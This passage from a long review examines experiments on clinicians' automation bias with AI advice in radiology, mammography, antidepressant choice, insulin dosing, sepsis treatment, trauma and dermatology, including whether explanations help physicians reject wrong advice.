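Two years later, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same eight cases to test one kind of explanation, arrows on the X-ray pointing to the area that had led to the diagnosis. Each of 223 physicians saw four cases with arrows and four without, and every diagnosis they were given was right. The researchers again varied whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or a human.

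Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already accurate and had little room to improve. On the hardest case, arrows appeared to help radiologists considerably too. Internal and emergency physicians who saw AI advice with arrows reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% of radiologists who saw human advice without arrows.

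But because the advice was always correct, the 5.7-point gain shows only that physicians followed correct advice more often with arrows. The experiment can't show whether arrows would also have made them accept more wrong advice. An arrow pointing to a normal patch of lung might expose an error, but an arrow pointing to the place where two ribs cross might equally make a false nodule more convincing.

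Gaube and colleagues left wrong advice out of their later experiment because they wanted to test an ideal system, and because a mistake or two among eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser as incompetent. Some evidence supports that worry. Physicians rated correct, unannotated advice from the AI at 4.96 in the earlier experiment, where it sometimes erred, and at 5.28 in the later one, where it didn't. Ratings for the human adviser hardly changed (5.28 and 5.26). The two experiments had different participants, but the pattern fits other research in which people forgave an AI's errors less readily than a person's.

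The researchers expected that physicians in the second experiment would also have followed wrong advice, because the two samples had performed similarly when given correct advice without annotations. They acknowledged that a study would have to test how explanations affect physicians who are given wrong advice.

### A marked region or a typical example

In 2022 a team led from Johns Hopkins University ran such a test, reusing the same X-rays and showing each participant six correct AI diagnoses and two wrong ones. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all practicing in the United States. Three quarters were still residents. For each case they read a short history, opened the X-ray in a viewer, and asked for the AI's advice when they were ready. They could then accept, edit or discard it.

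The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw a box drawn on the X-ray around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The second kind shows the general standard the AI supposedly applies rather than the reason for one particular reading. Radiologists on the team made both kinds by hand to imitate a good system.

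The table gives the results, with time measured from when the advice appeared. The last column uses the researchers' own score for quick trust, which divides how closely the physician's answer agreed with the AI's by the seconds the physician spent on the advice.

| Advice | Explanation | Accuracy | Average time on advice | Quick trust, relative to the typical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds | +1.37 |
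| Right | Typical example | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds | – |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds | +1.32 |
| Wrong | Typical example | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds | – |

When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were 7.5 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, which could easily be chance. Only 429 answers followed wrong advice, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. When the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes did worse on four of the eight X-rays and slightly or clearly better on the other four.

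Across all cases, physicians shown boxes were right 75.7% of the time, and those shown typical examples 70.7%. As in the invented example of explanation A, boxes would look better if judged only by this average, even though they did not detectably help physicians catch errors.

The quick-trust scores are more worrying. Boxes raised them almost equally for right and wrong advice, which the researchers took to mean that boxes encourage people to rely on the AI without checking it. The scores can't quite establish that, because a physician who uses the box to find the right spot and checks it quickly gets the same score as one who doesn't check at all. The distinction matters less for wrong advice, since physicians who quickly agreed with it were wrong whether or not they checked.

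On the whole, physicians also spent about as long on wrong AI advice as on right advice. They did not notice how the explanations affected them. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnosis, so a hospital would have learned little about which of the two designs to choose by asking its doctors.

The AI also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped the internal and emergency physicians only if the displayed confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-specialists find a box shown with high confidence especially persuasive, whereas radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical example shown with low confidence. Displaying confidence, which some researchers recommend as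 a protection against automation bias, can work only if the figure is lower when the AI is wrong.

These physicians looked at the X-ray before they saw any advice, yet only about a quarter of their answers were correct when the advice was wrong. In the 2021 experiment, which showed the advice alongside the X-ray, physicians rejected about 44% of wrong diagnoses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 researchers counted any rejection as correct, while the Johns Hopkins team required the right diagnosis. Still, looking at the image first clearly didn't protect physicians enough. They might have been readier to defend their own answers if they had been required to write them down before asking for advice.

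Everyone in this experiment used AI and got an explanation. The experiment therefore shows how a box compares with a typical example, but not whether either is better than an AI diagnosis with no explanation.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Wrong advice has had its largest effects on radiologists in studies of mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that guides what doctors do next. For a completed reading, it runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

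| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed by less than 3 points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A department that used a mostly accurate AI might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior readers until the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a real screening programme, such errors would send healthy women for further tests.

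Thomas Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the researchers had expected inexperienced readers to be misled but were surprised that the very experienced ones were too. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience.

These figures compare radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, and Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without AI in their abstract, so it is impossible to say how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists is harm from wrong suggestions. If they would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 45 points and right ones raised it by about 15. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, each effect was about 30 points. Some harm is very likely, because otherwise inexperienced radiologists working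 alone would get four out of five mammograms wrong.

This effect also can't be attributed to the AI's advice alone, because pictures of the interface published by RSNA show the results presented as a heatmap, which the user could turn off. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, but did not compare readings with and without the heatmap, so their results can't show whether it made incorrect suggestions more persuasive.

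### Comparisons with unaided reading

Two smaller studies include the missing baseline, which is how readers perform without AI. In the first, which Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

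The 32-point loss here is clearly harm, since the same people did better without the AI. The size of the loss is uncertain because the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors and tested only ten readers. The eye-tracking data suggest that such omission errors arise because readers pay less attention to unmarked cancers in the first place, rather than examining them and then deferring to the lack of a mark. Explanations attached to the AI's findings can't help with this kind of error, because there is no finding to explain.

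The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in the blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone and only 23.3% when they saw the false findings. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

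Experience seems to have protected readers more here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the evidence is 30 readings per group, from a handful of readers at each level. Without AI, the very experienced readers were no better than the inexperienced ones. Their advantage was that the AI's false findings did not change their ratings.

### What an explanation adds on mammograms

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), which Dratsch also co-wrote, describes a mammography experiment that did vary explanations when the AI's advice was wrong. It recruited 92 radiologists to rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one BI-RADS category and two by two categories.

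In the first part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to three groups. The first saw only the AI's suggestion, the second could also open a heatmap, and the third could open a heatmap and a list of how features such as the shape and density of a mass contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, marking areas likely to be malignant in red, less likely ones in yellow and the rest in green.

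Radiologists in all three groups followed both right and wrong suggestions. Explanations affected only certain ways of reaching a decision, and the researchers concluded that the effect was limited and could not overcome the influence of wrong suggestions. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that a heatmap or a feature list will restore the accuracy radiologists lose to bad advice.

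The experiment is weaker evidence against a moderate benefit. The researchers described it as a pilot, and its two parts divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 per group. Radiologists also had to click a button to see a heatmap, so some in the explanation groups may have seen few or none. This is realistic, because busy radiologists may not open explanations at work, but it means the experiment tested the effect of offering heatmaps more than the effect of seeing them.

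The second part of the study is relevant to the objection that clinicians in the Michigan trial did not know AI could be biased. All the radiologists could see the explanations. Before they started, some watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, some about its pitfalls and some about both, while a control group watched none. The warnings did not stop wrong suggestions from influencing radiologists either. However, the videos were far less than proper training, since they gave general facts about AI and no practice at spotting this system's errors.

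Explanations had much more room to help than to harm in these experiments. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated about 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was wrong and about 80% when it was right. An explanation that reliably exposed the errors could have raised the lower figure by as much as 60 points, while one that persuaded everyone to follow the wrong suggestions could have lowered it by only 20. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, accuracy with wrong advice was similarly low, near 25%. That experiment found no extra harm from boxes, but this is only mildly reassuring because most physicians were already following the wrong advice.

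The best evidence that an explanation can help radiologists is still Julian Senoner and colleagues' experiment with lung lesions, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy images, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from the healthy X-rays, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%. Heatmaps seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms.

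Heatmaps may have helped there and done so little on mammograms because the tasks differ. When an AI reports a lesion in a healthy lung, a radiologist can look at the coloured area and see that nothing is there. Most of the wrong mammogram suggestions in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study were off by a single category, so the question was often how suspicious an area looked, and colouring the area does little to settle that. This would fit Sánchez's hypothesis that AI assistance helps when clinicians can easily check its output, although Sánchez also warns that an explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians tell right output from wrong.

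## Wrong advice on treatment: antidepressants, insulin and sepsis

The X-ray and mammogram experiments tested clinicians' diagnoses, while other studies have tested their treatment decisions. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose can give half of it, but one who doubts a reported nodule mostly has to accept or reject it. Treatment questions also often have more than one defensible answer, so researchers usually score each choice against the judgement of a panel of specialists.

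### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors often pick antidepressants by trial and error, and about a third of patients haven't recovered after trying up to four. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug for patients described in vignettes.

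Each clinician saw 17 vignettes in random order, built from five invented patients whose names and ages changed each time. Five vignettes came without advice, as a baseline. The other 12 came with a recommendation that the clinicians believed a machine-learning model had made. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). These ratings determined which recommendations counted as right and how many points the clinicians' own choices earned.

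To create the wrong recommendations, the researchers put a drug that the panel had rated poor at the top of a list of five and kept the other four suggestions reasonable. In one vignette, the patient had heart disease due to high blood pressure and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is less preferred for such patients under guidelines.

The recommendations came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. The first, a feature-based explanation, listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The second gave prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The third was a placebo, a single line stating that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The placebo could show whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

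The table shows clinicians' average scores. Without advice they scored 0.357.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four conditions together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Correct recommendations raised the average score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, and the kind of explanation made no detectable difference. Wrong recommendations lowered it by 0.058, which was statistically significant. There were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so the two effects almost cancelled out, and clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it.

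In their abstract, Jacobs and colleagues single out the feature list, which they describe as limited but easy to interpret. Clinicians who saw it beside a wrong recommendation scored 0.095 below the baseline, the only one of the four drops that was significant by itself. But the baseline had no advice at all, so the drop combines the effect of the wrong recommendation with the effect of the list. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation and no explanation already scored 0.059 below the baseline. The list accounts for the remaining 0.036, with a rough 95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better. The feature list may well have made wrong advice more harmful, but the experiment doesn't establish it. There is better evidence that wrong advice did harm overall, and that none of the explanations clearly undid it.

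Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list was persuasive because it was short, since people tend to find simple explanations more probable. It may also have been persuasive because it gave clinicians nothing to judge the drug by. They could check that the patient had the listed symptoms and still not know whether the drug suited someone with those symptoms. The prescribing rules included reasons to avoid certain drugs, and clinicians who saw them lost the least accuracy, though the differences between explanations were too small to confirm this.

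The clinicians seem not to have noticed the harm. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations as only slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), and the type of explanation did not affect those ratings.

Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar chose it 5% of the time. Clinicians with greater familiarity were more confident but scored lower, as would be expected if they relied too little on a source that is right two times in three. However, 5% is also close to the rate expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. The researchers advertised the survey on social media and paid with a gift card, so some participants may have answered carelessly. If so, careful clinicians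 could respond more strongly to both good and bad advice than these averages indicate.

### Scrambled reasons for an insulin dose

In the antidepressant experiment, the recommended drug was wrong and the explanation made it look reasonable. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which researchers instead left the AI's dose unchanged and scrambled the reasons given for it.

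Eight clinicians in China, four junior and four senior, set insulin doses for 40 patients in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's dose in the second, and saw the dose with a list of contributing factors in the third. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units in the first round, 1.01 in the second and 0.89 in the third. Only the difference between the first and last rounds was significant, so it is uncertain how much the explanation itself helped. Their confidence rose faster than their accuracy, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49, and was significantly higher in both AI rounds than when they worked alone. Because the rounds always came in the same order, some of the improvement may come from seeing the same patients again.

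For ten cases, the researchers replaced the third-round explanation with a shuffled one and had experts check that none of the shuffled items made medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among the junior doctors. This suggests that the clinicians read the lists and were not merely reassured by having one.

The experiment can't support much more than that, because it had only four junior doctors and ten cases, and the researchers report no significance test for this comparison. They also measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, which doesn't separate real harm from a sensible reaction. A doctor who changed a good dose because of the nonsense list would lose points, but so could one who recognised the list as nonsense, kept a good dose and felt less sure of it.

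The result also does not show how clinicians treat wrong advice, because it concerns a faulty explanation attached to a dose from a fairly accurate model. The danger in that case is that doctors will abandon good advice because the reasons look bad.

### Weak advice for hard sepsis cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall until the organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They are often unsure how much of each to give, and too much or too little can kill.

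In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use AI recommendations for patients with sepsis. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI. Clinicians often followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others, rather than accepting or rejecting all of it, which the researchers called negotiation.

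Much of the same team then measured whether this kind of response leads to better decisions (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). They used a real model that compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases in a hospital database. For each of 12 treatment plans, the model calculates the share of those similar patients who died after receiving it, then recommends the plan with the lowest share.

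The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatment doctors had actually given. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors would most want help with these patients, so the researchers drew six hard cases from the database for their experiment. They did not plant the errors in the model's recommendations.

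In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each treated four to six of these patients on paper, choosing from 14 to 16 plans per patient. They had AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which served as the unaided baseline. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating, and one to four plans per patient qualified.

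The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. The first gave a single recommended treatment. The second listed the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death as options to consider. The third listed the one to three treatments with the highest predicted risk as options to avoid. The researchers expected the two less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them reason for themselves.

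| Format | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did 9.2 points better than physicians working alone, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between formats was that physicians did better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid.

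The advantage over working alone also depends on the method of analysis. The researchers had preregistered a comparison of the full seven-point ratings but later switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. Under the original plan, the single recommendation still did better than the options to avoid, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and its lead over no AI was smaller. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that poor advice did not worsen these physicians' decisions, but only weak evidence that it improved them.

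Even the first of those findings is unusual. If the physicians had followed the advice, they would have lost about 15 points. In the Michigan trial and the mammography experiments, most of the damage came from clinicians following wrong advice.

### How physicians adapted the recommendation

To see how the physicians avoided that damage, Sivaraman and colleagues placed all the plans on a grid. One axis was the fluid decision, from removing fluid with diuretics to giving more than a litre, and the other was the vasopressor decision, from none to several. They classed a physician's choice as "Mentioned" if the AI had named it, "Adjacent" if it matched a named plan on one axis and was one step away on the other, and "Other" if it was neither.

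A physician who chooses an Adjacent plan accepts the AI's decision on either fluids or vasopressors and changes the other by one step. The usual definition of adherence would count this as rejecting the advice, because the final plan doesn't match the AI's.

When physicians saw a single recommendation, they chose the Mentioned plan in 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% without AI. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, so some physicians did over-rely on the AI. Physicians chose Adjacent plans less often when the advice was good (21.3% of choices, down from 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8%, up from 25.5%). In the poor-advice cases, Adjacent plans were far more likely than Other plans to be optimal. The researchers call this pattern advice adaptation.

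One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and signs of fluid in her lungs. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a plan that made the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The AI could not have suggested that plan, because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

The researchers' explanation is that a surprising recommendation makes physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards the AI's advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. Seven participants wrote that they had thought harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven comments from 158 respondents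 are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the physicians' choices.

The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. It covers only six cases. Judging from the percentages, the single recommendation was good in two of them and poor in four, so different patients might have given a different result. The shift towards Adjacent plans under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), though it differed significantly from the shift away from them under good advice.

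It also matters that the specialists' preferred plan was often only one step from the AI's. A physician who moved towards the AI's plan without fully adopting it could therefore arrive at the right one. If the best plan had been at the opposite corner of the grid, moving towards the AI's plan would have taken the physician further from it.

### Why a choice of options did no better

The two formats meant to leave physicians more freedom protected them less against poor advice. Physicians who saw options to consider picked one of the listed plans more often than unaided physicians did, whether the advice was good or poor. When it was poor, they took a listed plan in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. They did not shift towards Adjacent plans. Having several options seems to have turned the task into choosing from a list. Researchers have since asked whether ranked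 lists of diagnoses from language models encourage the same over-reliance.

A physician who always chose from the longer list would have made an optimal choice about as rarely as one who always followed the single recommendation (31.2% against 31.8%). The list always contained that recommendation, but the extra options did not raise the chance of including a good plan that physicians could recognise. Several participants were also frustrated to receive opposing suggestions with similar predicted risks. Physicians can question a single recommendation directly, but they first have to reconcile two or three that conflict.

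Correct warnings about which options to avoid had little effect, because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway. When the AI warned against a good plan, physicians' use of that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 of the physicians in this group wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that simple advice let physicians give more attention to the patient. The three groups rated their systems about equally usable, so ease of use probably doesn't explain the difference.

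### Trauma decisions made against the clock

Another way to preserve clinicians' autonomy is to leave out the recommendation and show only organised information. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems. Participants listened to a recording of about 90 seconds describing an injured child's condition, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

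Each participant handled 12 children based on real cases. For three there was no AI. For another three, a screen collected the findings as they came up in the recording and flagged abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the screen did the same and, when the recording ended, also showed a risk level and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. Three of these 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

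The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a significant difference. Information alone did not significantly improve on no AI, and the two AI conditions did not differ significantly. Accuracy was also not detectably different between decisions with right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47).

Many of the clinicians had already decided, so that last result may not mean they were good at resisting errors. The 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation break down as follows.

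| What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Participant moved on before the recommendation appeared | 31 |
| Answer already chosen and not changed | 55 |
| Switched from the right answer to the wrong one | 2 |
| Switched from the wrong answer to the right one | 1 |
| First answer given after the recommendation, right | 6 |
| First answer given after the recommendation, wrong | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 1 |

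When participants had the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation, they switched to a wrong answer in only two of 31 decisions (6%). When they had the wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation, they corrected it in 15 of 66 decisions (23%). The counts are small, but the difference is consistent with clinicians being able to tell good advice from bad.

The same timing weakens the case for recommendations. Participants often gave their final answers while the recording was playing, before any recommendation was visible. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with information alone, although the screens were identical up to that point. The recommendations can't have caused this gap, which may come from chance or the mix of cases. It accounts for some of the advantage the researchers credit to recommendations.

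### What lets a clinician repair bad advice

The sepsis experiment suggests that it helps when a decision comes in degrees. Researchers who study dosing measure how far advice moves a person with

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose).

If a doctor would have given 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150, the influence score is 0.25. Someone deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia can effectively score only 0 or 1. Moving partway toward wrong advice limits the damage and lets the doctor keep whatever is sound in it.

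But being able to adjust the AI's advice isn't enough to protect clinicians from its errors. BI-RADS ratings for mammograms also run along an ordered scale, yet radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment still followed wrong suggestions, most of which were a single step off. Wrong advice also lowered accuracy in choosing antidepressants, a treatment decision in which a doctor can't pick a drug halfway between two others. The sepsis physicians had two linked decisions and could trust the AI on one of them. They were also unusually well equipped to do so, since 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years and 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis.

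The size of the error also matters. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians set fluid and vasopressor doses, saw AI advice, and set the doses again. Some of the advice was unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them automatically. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, physicians changed their minds only 5% of the time.

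Such errors are easier to catch than a plausible wrong drug, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe may have inflated the figure. The influence scores in their study did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. This is less reassuring than the 83%, because the same score means a larger change in dose when the advice is extreme. A doctor who starts at 100 ml an hour and moves a quarter of the way towards 1,100 ends up at 350. Doctors protect patients best by adapting advice that is nearly right and rejecting advice that is absurd. Errors too large to correct with one adjustment and too plausible to alarm anyone may be the most dangerous, but none of these experiments varied the size of the error to test this.

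Explanations had little visible influence in these studies. The sepsis physicians who saw a single recommendation were told only that it came from the outcomes of 100 similar patients. Across the three formats, 23 participants asked for a fuller explanation of the AI's advice, but they adapted the advice without one. In the simulated ward, the screen showed four explanations beside each dose, including the factors that had mattered most and the predicted change in the risk of death. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. Unsafe advice drew more attention than safe advice, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations. The group was too small to rule out a modest shift in attention to the explanations. The physicians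 rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

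## Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer with faulty or explained AI

Explanations may help more in diagnosing skin cancer than in treatment decisions because they are easier to check. Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface, and they have established names for the patterns they see. An AI can explain its diagnosis in the same terms, and the dermatologist can check the image for the pattern.

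### Faulty probabilities

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), an earlier online study, tested simpler kinds of support. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler of the Medical University of Vienna led the study, which had 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They assigned each image one of seven diagnoses, first without support and then with it.

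The support took four forms. Showing the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing the same kind of list based on the votes of earlier human readers also helped. Showing only the probability of cancer did not improve accuracy, and neither did showing similar images with known diagnoses.

The similar images came closest to an explanation, because they let the doctor compare the patient's lesion with confirmed cases. The screen showed the four nearest matches from each of the seven categories, and participants had to infer a diagnosis from them. This took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 for the list of probabilities, and participants enlarged fewer images as they went on. The result applies only to this display, and the researchers acknowledge that a better design might help.

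In the part of the experiment that tested faulty AI, 155 participants saw only the AI's list of probabilities, the most useful kind of AI support. Some images came with the AI's real output, and for others the researchers rearranged the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Compared with their unaided answers, the median participant scored 9.5 percentage points higher with the real output and 6.3 points lower with the altered output.

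Tschandl and colleagues plot these losses for five levels of experience but don't give the numbers, so it is unclear how much more novices lost than experts. They report that every group was susceptible. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, an informal account of the work, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that "novices and experts alike" did worse with the faulty AI than without AI. Only 14 participants had more than ten years' experience, so any estimate for experts would be imprecise.

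The first part of the experiment suggests that novices are more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis 26.0% of the time after seeing AI support, and experts 14.7%. Novices also tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they had been confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly participants answered. But novices make fewer correct diagnoses on their own, so wrong advice can lower their scores in fewer cases.

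A random wrong diagnosis will often look implausible, so the 6.3 points may understate the harm from an AI's natural mistakes. In the first part, participants whose diagnosis differed from the AI's top diagnosis usually kept their own only if the AI ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. An AI would therefore be especially persuasive when it gave a wrong diagnosis a high probability and ranked the right one near the bottom.

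Such failures can happen without tampering. The same AI's share of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. The researchers left open whether explanations would protect doctors from a faulty AI.

The researchers did find a use for heatmaps in teaching. The AI was better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, growths caused by sun damage, and its heatmaps for this diagnosis covered more of the skin around the lesion than its heatmaps for other diagnoses. The researchers guessed that the AI was responding to sun damage in the surrounding skin. When they taught 189 medical students to look for it, accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Colour outside the lesion pointed to a real clue here, whereas colour outside the lungs revealed a flaw in the Michigan trial, so a clinician can't judge a heatmap just by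 whether it stays within the expected area.

### Reasons in the dermatologist's own terms

A heatmap colours the area where the AI found something, but the doctor has to guess what it found. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) argue that this invites confirmation bias. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds something suspicious there, they will assume the AI relied on the same thing. The researchers built a system that names the feature and marks its location.

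Fourteen dermatologists first annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and ordinary moles. They knew the correct diagnosis for each image, chose the features that supported it from a fixed list, and marked where those features were. The list included black dots at the edge of the lesion as a sign of melanoma, and a single pattern in a single colour as a sign of a mole. The AI learned to detect these features and diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features. Its training minimised

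total error = error in the predicted features + 10 × mismatch between the AI's heatmap and the areas the dermatologists had marked.

The diagnosis therefore follows from the listed features, whereas a heatmap is computed after the diagnosis is made. But it remains unclear how the AI detects each feature. If it wrongly detects two melanoma features, it presents the false alarm in the same professional language as a correct melanoma diagnosis. The researchers also trained it to give reasons that resemble a dermatologist's, and they accept that this may stop it from finding patterns that people miss.

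They tested the system on 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. In the first phase, each person diagnosed 15 images without AI, chose reasons from the list and marked the relevant areas. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's diagnosis. After another two weeks or more, they saw them with both the diagnosis and the AI's reasons for it. The researchers did not tell them that the images were repeats. In the second and third phases, the clinicians also rated their trust in each AI decision.

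| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
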